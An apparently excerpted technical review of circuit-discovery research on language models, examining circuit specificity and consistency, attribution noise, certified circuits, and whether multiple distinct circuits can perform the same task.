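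The same problem complicates the comparison between components and neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a component circuit disables most of the model's MLP neurons, whereas the neuron circuits at $K=10\%$ contain between 0.07 and 2.9 per cent of them. The two ablations therefore differ in the amount they remove as well as in granularity. If amount matters, the gap for neurons should shrink as their circuits grow, and it does. Between $K=10\%$ and $K=30\%$, it falls from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. In the earlier version, RelP component circuits at $K=1\%$ had an average gap of about 18 points, not far below the 22 points for neurons at $K=10\%$, although addition accounted for most of it.

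Granularity may still matter, since a neuron circuit, unlike a component circuit, can leave out the parts of a block that serve other tasks. But the experiment does not show how much of the difference granularity causes. A fairer comparison would adjust the size of both kinds of circuit until each did the same moderate damage to its own task, then measure the damage to the other tasks.

### Circuits of unequal size

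Even at a fixed $K$, task circuits differ in size, modestly for components and much more for neurons. With RelP at $K=10\%$, Qwen3-4B's task circuits range from 67 components for addition to 108 for Boolean logic. With EAP-IG, Gemma 2 2B's circuit for ARC Challenge has 173 neurons, and its circuit for CopyColors has 6,874, about 40 times as many.

This can distort the gap for a single task in either direction. For ARC Challenge, the comparison is between removing 173 neurons and removing an average of about 2,570. For CopyColors, it is between removing 6,874 neurons and removing an average of about 1,230. A neuron circuit for ARC Challenge would have to be far more specific per neuron to achieve the same gap as one for CopyColors.

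The average over all tasks is less vulnerable. Suppose that the damage from removing a circuit depended only on its size and was the same for every task. If $f_B$ is the damage from removing task $B$'s circuit, the gaps for $n$ tasks would add up to

$$\sum_A \left(f_A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A} f_B\right) = \sum_A f_A - \sum_B f_B = 0.$$

Circuit size alone cannot produce an average gap of 29.4 points, because each circuit's damage is added once to its own task's specificity and subtracted, in total, once from that of the other tasks. Size could contribute to the gap if the most fragile tasks also had the largest circuits. This may be true of CopyColors, which has a very large neuron circuit and a lot of accuracy to lose. But Addition's circuit in Gemma 2 2B is about a third of the average size of the others, so its specificity is high despite the disadvantage of a small circuit.

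At $K=1\%$, the difference in circuit size favours addition. In the earlier version, the RelP circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B had eight components, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about two. The circuit for Boolean logic was empty, so removing it does no damage. The large gaps at this setting therefore suggest that addition may have specific components, but they don't measure how specific those components are.

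### The missing sufficiency test and the choice of ablation

Li and Subramani did not report whether any circuit could perform its task alone. Researchers explaining one task usually adjust a circuit's size until it reproduces the model's behaviour, then try to remove unnecessary parts. The study's circuits were not refined this way, so some may be much larger than necessary and others may lack essential parts. Low specificity in an oversized circuit would be unsurprising, and it would not imply that a smaller, sufficient circuit also had low specificity.

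Such a test would be somewhat hard to add. The LessWrong post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three published circuits, including the one for IOI, and finds that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to the experimental set-up. To be useful, the test would have to report results from several set-ups. It would be most informative for the neuron circuits. If the recurring addition neurons could produce correct sums with the attention heads left running, low reuse would matter much less. Otherwise, the neurons that vary from prompt to prompt would be part of the explanation.

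Zero ablation removes any constant output that later layers rely on, so an MLP block can appear vital to all six tasks even if it has no role in choosing the answer. Mean ablation keeps that output, so it should do less damage to unrelated tasks, and more of the remaining damage should reflect the loss of information that the model uses. Li and Subramani used both methods, but mean ablation is the better guide to whether a shared block does more than keep the network within its usual range.

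Replacing outputs with their averages does not remove the other difficulties. Ablating a circuit that contains nearly every MLP block still removes most of the model's ability to process the prompt, even if each block keeps producing a typical output. The choice of reference prompts also matters in a cross-ablation, where the circuit comes from one task and the test prompts from another. Averaging over the tested task's prompts may preserve the signal that the answer should be a letter, while averaging over the other task's prompts may push the model towards the wrong format. The same circuit could therefore look more or less specific depending on which prompts are used for the average.

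### Scale and type of task

Li and Subramani state that their results come from small models. A larger model might have the capacity for circuits that are both stable across a task's examples and distinct from those of other tasks, which would remove the conflict between the two criteria, but the conflict might equally persist. The five models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and two are instruction-tuned versions of two others, so they cover too narrow a range to establish a trend.

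They also tested only tasks with short, fixed answers. Tasks that require the model to generate a longer text or work through several steps might show different patterns of reuse. Three of the six tasks require the model to choose a letter, and two of those are the same exam at different levels of difficulty. An average over "other tasks" therefore compares an ARC circuit with two similar tasks and three dissimilar ones, but an addition circuit with five dissimilar ones. Subtraction would have been a stricter comparison, since an addition circuit could be highly specific among these six tasks and still be a circuit for arithmetic in general.

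## Why examples of one task can yield different circuits

Most of the neurons in Li and Subramani's per-example circuits changed from one prompt to the next, but low reuse alone doesn't establish the cause. The model may use the same parts every time while noisy scores make the method pick different ones. The model may process differently worded prompts with different parts. Or the researcher may have grouped together problems that the model solves in different ways. The variation is an artefact only in the first case, and reducing the noise won't remove it in the other two.

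### Noise in the scores

An edge's score can vary between prompts even without measurement error. For a fixed prompt and its corrupted version, ablating an edge has one exact effect on the answer. Méloux and colleagues measured these exact effects and found that they varied widely, so the edges mattered more on some prompts than on others. Estimating the effects with gradients adds error to this variation.

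Neither kind of variation necessarily changes the circuit. An edge whose effect ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 may still outrank every other edge on every prompt. Averaging over prompts also greatly reduces the effect of variation. Even if an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean ($1/\sqrt{1000}$), which should affect only edges close to the cutoff. A per-example circuit doesn't benefit from averaging because it uses a single score for each part.

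Averaged circuits were nevertheless unstable when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts. Each resampled (bootstrap) dataset repeats some prompts and typically omits over a third of the originals. The researchers also repeated the circuit search on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits for the five combinations of model and task that went through all three tests.

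| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Some of this instability comes from circuits that often fail to reproduce the model's answers. In the bootstrap experiment, the IOI circuits for the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on 66 and 69 per cent of prompts, so it is unsurprising that their membership kept changing. But the later-year circuits were about as unstable, even though they disagreed with the model on only 21 per cent of prompts.

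Circuit size also affects overlap. In a related comparison of search settings, the standard method's IOI circuits for the Llama models had just seven edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge share six of eight distinct edges, so their overlap is 0.75, below the suggested minimum of 0.8. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun) had only one edge, which appeared in every resample. This perfect score raises the overall bootstrap average from 0.50 to 0.56.

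An overlap score also treats every edge as equally important, so variation in peripheral edges may hide a stable core, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They produced 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the search settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits.

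Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in wording even though sampling noise alters individual edges. But the two results may not be directly comparable. Bootstrap results should vary about as much as results from fresh samples of the same size, yet the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and 15 per cent in the experiment with new prompts. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling.

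A better score removes some of the estimation error. EAP-IG gives every point on the path between the two prompts equal weight, even where the part's output barely moves. CEAP, the method proposed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weights each gradient by how far the output moves there:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} g_c(z_k)\cdot\big(a_c(z_{k+1}) - a_c(z_k)\big),$$

where $a_c(z_k)$ is the output of part $c$ at point $z_k$ and $g_c$ is the gradient, as before.

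The paper proves that EAP-IG and CEAP can rank parts differently, using an example with two parts that contribute separately to the answer. The first part's output rises in three stages, by 1/3, 1 and 1/3. The answer rises by the same amount in the first and last stages but does not respond in the middle one, so the part contributes 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives 1.11. CEAP correctly gives 2/3. The second part's output rises by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore wrongly ranks the first part higher.

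The resampling test used four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and kept each template separate, because a better score cannot remove real differences between templates. In this test, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also make the model's mechanism seem to differ between prompts when it doesn't. The same paper describes a prompt on which a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Calculating the score involves dividing by the change in the full model's behaviour between the corrupted and clean prompts, so a trivial error looks enormous when that change is close to zero. If a task circuit scores terribly on a few prompts, the model has not necessarily used another mechanism on them. Adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing mostly avoids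 the problem.

### Wording

GPT-2 small uses very different edges for subject-verb agreement when prompts are worded differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

In one case, a circuit from one prompt made the model favor the wrong verb forms on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb. Their circuits overlapped by 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With only the first prompt's circuit running, the difference was −0.22. Running only the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt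 lowered the difference there from 0.35 to 0.26, so that circuit largely worked on the other prompt despite the low overlap.

These templates differ in grammar as well as phrasing. After "The book from the shelves", the verb must agree with the first noun, while after "The teachers said the parent", it must agree with the nearest one. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get only the second template right, so it would be reasonable for a model to use different parts for the two. If the two groups of circuits follow this division, their lack of overlap reflects the difference in grammar as much as any sensitivity to wording.

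IOI is a cleaner test because changing the template doesn't change the task. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt without using corrupted prompts. They started with the components that directly raise the correct name's score. For each attention head among them, they removed incoming signals, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attended where it had before. They recorded the removed signals as edges of the circuit, then repeated the procedure on the heads that sent those signals. They did this for prompts with 15 phrasings and both orders of the names, then grouped the circuits by similarity.

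For GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. Prompts that began "When Mary and John" and continued with "John gave" formed one group, and prompts that began "When John and Mary" formed the other. Phrasing made no visible difference within either group. For Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the phrasing. Sensitivity to the prompt template therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can't assume that the templates that matter in one model will matter in another.

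The two kinds of GPT-2 circuit share many signals, but one name mover head receives markedly different input in each. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the name with that mark. When the right name comes first, this cue would pick out the wrong person, so the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions offer a plausible reason why the same head would need different input, but they are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted better than chance when tested.

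Franco and colleagues found that circuits in a multilingual model grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese prompts with the same name order were more alike than circuits for English prompts with different orders. The distance between two languages' circuits also tracked how closely related the languages are, with a correlation of 0.88, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

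Méloux and colleagues still found high overlap under paraphrasing, possibly because they compared averaged circuits. If each dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the average can stay much the same even when every template has its own circuit.

A model with fewer connections might have to use one circuit for all wordings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tests this idea on models trained with most of their weights set to zero. When the task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, overlap between the circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But overlap between the circuits of different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for everything. Greater consistency is weak evidence for a shared mechanism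 when specificity falls with it. Overlap between templates was also higher in a conventional model, at 0.37, than in the sparse model closest to it in performance, at 0.31.

### Tasks that contain several mechanisms

One circuit found from a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding examples was faithful to both tasks, and Rai and colleagues got similar results with other tasks and models. In all ten pairs of tasks they tested with EAP-IG, the circuit from the mixture scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than running no circuit, while a circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both.

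The mixture does not need to be equal. In that last pair, the circuit reached 88 per cent of a dedicated IOI circuit's score once IOI prompts made up just 30 per cent of the data, and matched that score at 40 per cent. So a sizeable minority of unusual prompts could add a second mechanism to a circuit without lowering its faithfulness.

The effect depends on the scoring method. With the simpler gradient score, two of nine pairs failed to show it. One was the original mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, where the circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. But ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect, reproduced the result for IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mechanisms can merge.

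A deliberate mixture of examples shows that an averaged circuit can hide two mechanisms, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks involve more than one. The transfer tests between variants of one task provide some evidence on this, and their results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
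| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions, and one of these pairs differed only in the order of the names. This fits the results of Franco and colleagues, whose very different method also indicated that name order matters in that model. Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" was one of the changes that stopped transfer in both directions.

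These numbers depend on how failure is defined. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than an allowance for variation between samples of test prompts. The median allowance was 5.6 percentage points, and for arithmetic it was as low as 1.3, so some failures could be small differences in score. The allowance does not include the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they changed the prompts used to *find* a circuit, so some failures may come from that variation instead of a difference in mechanism.

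One-way transfer, the most common result, is compatible with a single mechanism that some prompts use only in part. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits from groups made up mainly of three-number sums also worked for two-number sums, but circuits from groups of two-number sums did not work for three-number sums. This would be expected if adding a third number requires the same parts and a few more. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs of groups with no transfer in either direction as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms.

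Different mechanisms may have no sharp boundary between them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuits for neighbouring positions in a list of eight shared 0.60 to 0.76 of their edges. The overlap declined steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions, and transfer weakened in the same way. The circuits for the two ends look like different mechanisms, but it is hard to say where one stops and the other begins, so there may be no definite number of mechanisms for this task.

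### What the remedies fix

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, and compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt. They then group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm and run the usual search on each group to find one circuit. If half of the prompts for task 1 in the invented model used $\{a,b\}$ and half used $\{c,d\}$, the method should return these as two circuits instead of merging them.

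The method clearly separates different tasks. It sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Within a task, it also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. But the circuits from these groups worked on clearly different variants in only four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern in a fifth, and random splits produced a boundary between variants in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups within a task by hand, because the automatic rule produced too many. Since the groups come from attribution scores, noise in the scores can create false groups or hide real ones.

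A researcher can instead choose one real circuit to represent each group. Franco and colleagues pick the per-example circuit that is closest on average to the others in its group. Unlike an average, this circuit cannot combine parts that no single prompt uses together, although it may include quirks of the prompt it came from. When the groups match a visible feature of the prompts, such as name order, a researcher can also easily tell which circuit should apply to a new prompt. But there is no complete list of templates, and the circuits for known templates may not apply to a new one.

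Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address noise. Their method runs in four steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run any circuit-finding method on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each part.
4. Keep a part if it almost always appears, exclude it if it almost never does, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

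If a decision requires agreement above a threshold $\tau$, then with 99.9 per cent confidence it will stay the same after any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, their default for image models, the formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6 = 1.17$, so the guarantee covers a single edit. They report guarantees for as many as 59 edits, but by the same formula that requires deleting nearly 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which is feasible only with a large dataset.

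The method removed many parts without reducing accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for IOI needed 13 per cent of the model's edges to answer every prompt correctly, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary EAP-IG circuit. For the later-year task, the certified circuit needed 1 per cent and the ordinary one 4 per cent. In an image model, the neurons that the method left out of a circuit for digital watches tended to respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches.

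The accuracy of the image circuits is hard to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full model 7 per cent. Testing the circuits on other classes too, which amounts to a specificity test, would show how much of that improvement comes from recognising the object.

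Certification also doesn't separate mixed mechanisms. Nearly every large subsample will contain the same mixture of prompts, so the method will certify the parts of both mechanisms together. It may discard a mechanism that only a few prompts use, because the mechanism's parts appear in some subsamples but not others. It would therefore make sense to look for groups of prompts first, then certify each group's circuit.

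### What inconsistency counts against

If the inconsistency shrinks when the researcher uses more data, a better score or exact ablations, it is evidence against the method. If it persists and the circuits fail to transfer, the claim about the circuit is in doubt, though it may only need narrowing. For example, a circuit found on prompts with one name order can explain those prompts well but be a poor explanation of IOI in general.

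Researchers disagree more about whether it also counts against the definition of the task. Rai and colleagues would use the model's computation to set the boundaries of a task, so that a circuit explains a mechanism instead of a task chosen in advance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly suggests defining a task as the collection of samples that engage the same circuit. This would make tasks easier to study, but it would also make every task consistent by definition, because a researcher could keep dividing the prompts until all those in a group shared a circuit, if necessary down to one prompt per group.

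To avoid that, the groups should predict something about prompts that weren't used to form them. Name order is a promising basis for grouping prompts in GPT-2 small, because anyone can see it in a new prompt and then test whether the expected circuit works. A cluster that nobody can describe is much less useful, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to such clusters.

The human definition of a task also still matters when the goal is to predict or change behaviour. Someone who edits a circuit to improve a model's arithmetic or change which requests it refuses will want the edit to work however a user phrases the prompt. If the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, redefining the task will not make the edit more reliable. The same paper concludes that success on the available templates does not guarantee success on unseen ones, and suggests using the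 similarity between templates' circuits as a rough guide to how far to trust an edit.

The paper goes further and treats separate circuits as a weakness of current models. It informally describes a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with one algorithm, so a model that uses several algorithms is storing redundant ones. This view seems right for IOI, where the order of the names doesn't change the answer. It is less convincing for subject-verb agreement, where some prompts require the model to ignore the nearest noun and others don't.

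Apart from noise and the definition of the task, circuits may disagree because several fit equally well, so that even unlimited data would not single one out. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, called non-identifiability, from the instability they measured. Their results are compatible with non-identifiability but do not establish it, since finite samples and estimation error could also explain them.

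## Different circuits that do the same job

If several circuits fit a task equally well, a researcher who finds only one has no grounds for calling it *the* circuit. A language model contains too many possible circuits to check how often several fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to search completely.

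### Tiny networks with many explanations

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, accepting a reading only if every neuron's activity consistently matched the output of its gate. On average, a circuit had 536 acceptable readings.

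The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and answer 1 if either holds. To test whether certain neurons hold one of these intermediate results, the researchers copied in the neurons' activity from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

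The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because the circuits did not have to be minimal and two of them may differ only by a neuron that contributes nothing. But such neurons can't explain why two different algorithms fit the same network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer explanations too, since they use the same parts for many tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also trains small networks on logical tasks. It finds more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

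Researchers sometimes find different circuits because they have asked slightly different questions. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* finds that even in transformers compiled from known programs, the correct set of edges depends on whether the researcher ablates with zeros or with activity from other prompts. All three search methods could recover the reference circuit perfectly when the search used the same type of ablation as the reference.

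### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits per task in GPT-2 small. Their method gives every edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. The function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Gradient descent then adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

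$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}},$$

where the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each goal. The fidelity term rewards a circuit that performs the task alone, with all other edges set to zero. The sparsity term penalises large circuits, and the completeness term pushes the rest of the model towards guessing. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term,

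$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $R$ contains the edges of circuits already found. Reusing an old edge now has a cost, so the search does it only when the edge helps enough to make up for that.

On IOI this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each gave the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9 per cent. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starts overlapped by 18.5 per cent, so even the ordinary search returned quite different circuits. On eight other tasks, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

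The two IOI circuits look much more alike when compared by their components, which are attention heads (with inputs and outputs counted separately) and MLP blocks. By this measure they overlap by 64.2 per cent. This overlap reveals little, however, because each circuit contains about 70 per cent of the components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit added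 less than 10 points, so much of the difference between the circuits may lie in edges that have little effect on accuracy.

Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit from these 11 edges, and it scored 86.7 per cent. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent.

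Chen and colleagues also barred the search from using any of the three edges. It then found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent on IOI. When they divided the prompts by name order and searched each half separately, the search found good circuits without those edges. They conclude that the edges seem essential only because IOI combines two tasks. But dividing the prompts also makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name without detecting which name occurs twice.

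### Whether the search builds its own solution

The three-edge circuit may get the right answer in a different way from the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 normally lowers the score of the right name. In the three-edge circuit, this head receives no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. The repeated name would then get twice as much attention as the other name. If the head suppresses the names it attends to, it would suppress the repeated name more, leaving the right name with the higher score. This explanation is only an inference from the wiring.

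With the three edges removed, the rest of the model ranks the right name higher on only 31 per cent of prompts, so it must rank the repeated name, the giver's, higher on about 69 per cent. That makes it a mediocre circuit for naming the giver, but it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-2 small normally uses the remaining edges for that purpose.

A search over tens of thousands of edges might create many such solutions. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) even looks for useful subnetworks in a transformer with random weights. If choosing which connections to keep can produce a behaviour in an untrained network, finding a circuit in a trained one does not prove that training put it there. *Break It Down* (2023), which also trains masks to find subnetworks, therefore repeats the procedure on randomly initialised models as a control. It acknowledges that if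 the procedure succeeded on those models, the subnetworks' behaviour would be unrelated to anything the original model had learned.

Chen and colleagues' experiments do not include a control of this kind. One such control would be to run their search on GPT-2 small with random weights. Another would be to search the trained model for a circuit that performs a task the model itself does not, such as consistently naming the giver. If either search succeeded with about 1,000 edges, the two IOI circuits would be weak evidence about how the model works.

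The completeness scores do not settle the matter either. When Chen and colleagues removed either IOI circuit, the rest of the model scored about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. This low score is partly a product of the search method, so it is weaker evidence of necessity than it seems. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that the completeness term drives the remaining network towards random predictions.

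Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as alternatives that are both active during normal operation. But the model fails when one circuit is removed, even though 93 per cent of the other's edges remain, which also conflicts with the idea of two independent mechanisms. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the remaining circuit can't work while the rest of the network is running.

How much the circuits vary between runs depends on what the search requires of them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a similar method that tries to match the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly on IOI, every pair of circuits overlapped by at least 34 per cent. When they required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, the minimum fell to 6 per cent. They think the higher figure makes the circuits look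 more stable than they are. The difference could equally arise because the looser requirement admits circuits that get the right name in ways the model does not.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the answer, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some must have the same sum after rounding, and those circuits should behave alike. But two circuits can behave like each other without behaving like the model, so the proof has to assume that both stay close to the model's output. The counting also works only for small sets of prompts. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which gives at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The number of possible rounded results at least doubles with every prompt, so with 156 prompts a match is no longer guaranteed.

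### Circuits from common and rare tokens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids some of these difficulties by testing whether different circuits are interchangeable. It uses Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public, so the frequency of every token is known. In the copying task, each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens, and the first five tokens again, and the model has to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from the same frequency band, so token rarity varies between prompts while the task stays the same.

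The study extracted 75 circuits, using three runs for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition in each of five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and discards an edge if removing it barely changes the model's output.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two from the same band. The gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the models, more than chance would explain. In the four larger models, rare tokens also gave slightly larger circuits. A researcher who looked only at structure could have reported that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

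The functional tests gave little support to that conclusion. The study started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added edges improved accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the share that transferred ranged from 81 to 97 per cent. About nine in ten of the supposedly band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three runs on their own band.

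Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of circuit accuracy in the largest model, but edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99 per cent of the performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This pattern would make sense if the model has several interchangeable connections and the search keeps different ones each time, so that few of them appear in every circuit.

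The study also copied the model's internal state at the final token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence, because the copying worked best in late layers (the second-to-last or last layer in some models), where the state may already contain the answer. It shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form, but they could still compute it differently.

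To check that its method could have found a difference if one existed, the study trained ten small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same route and 0.21 between circuits for different routes. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, but it might miss two mechanisms that share most of their parts. The experiment also does not rule out differences in what the same component does at different token positions.

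A replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar transfer, at 94 to 99 per cent. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that task, so the size difference seems specific to the copying task.

### Connections and the parts they join

These differences appear only under the strict test, which blocks every connection outside the circuit. The looser test keeps all of a part's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them.

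Keeping every outgoing connection can add many edges to a circuit. When Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this to one benchmark circuit in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, it grew from 30 edges to 587. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the core shared by all five conditions in the largest model scored 12 per cent under the strict test and about 97 per cent under the looser one, an inflation of 85 points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points.

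The looser test, which restores every outgoing connection, also can't distinguish two circuits that contain the same components but connect them differently. A researcher might then credit the chosen edges with a result that depends on edges outside the circuit. Circuits of whole components can still be valid, since a claim about a component includes all of its connections, but a claim about particular edges requires testing those edges.

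### Telling one mechanism from several

When different circuits can do the same job, measuring consistency or specificity by overlap alone can mislead researchers. Low overlap between the circuits for two prompts may mean that the model solves them differently, or that the search chose arbitrarily among equivalent edges. Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is just as ambiguous. A researcher might call edges specific to task 1 because they are absent from task 2's circuit, although another run of the search would have put them in both.

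An overlap score should therefore be paired with a transfer test. If a circuit found on one prompt or group of prompts also works on another, low overlap between the circuits found on each is poor evidence that the mechanisms differ. Successful transfer does not prove that there is only one mechanism, since a large circuit may contain two. Removing the circuits helps distinguish these possibilities.

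| Possible explanation | Running one circuit on the other's prompts | Removing one circuit from the model |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, for which the search picks different edges | Works | Breaks the task on all prompts |
| Two complete pathways, each of which can handle every prompt | Works | Leaves the task intact unless the other circuit goes too |
| A separate mechanism for each kind of prompt | Fails | Breaks the task only on that circuit's own prompts |

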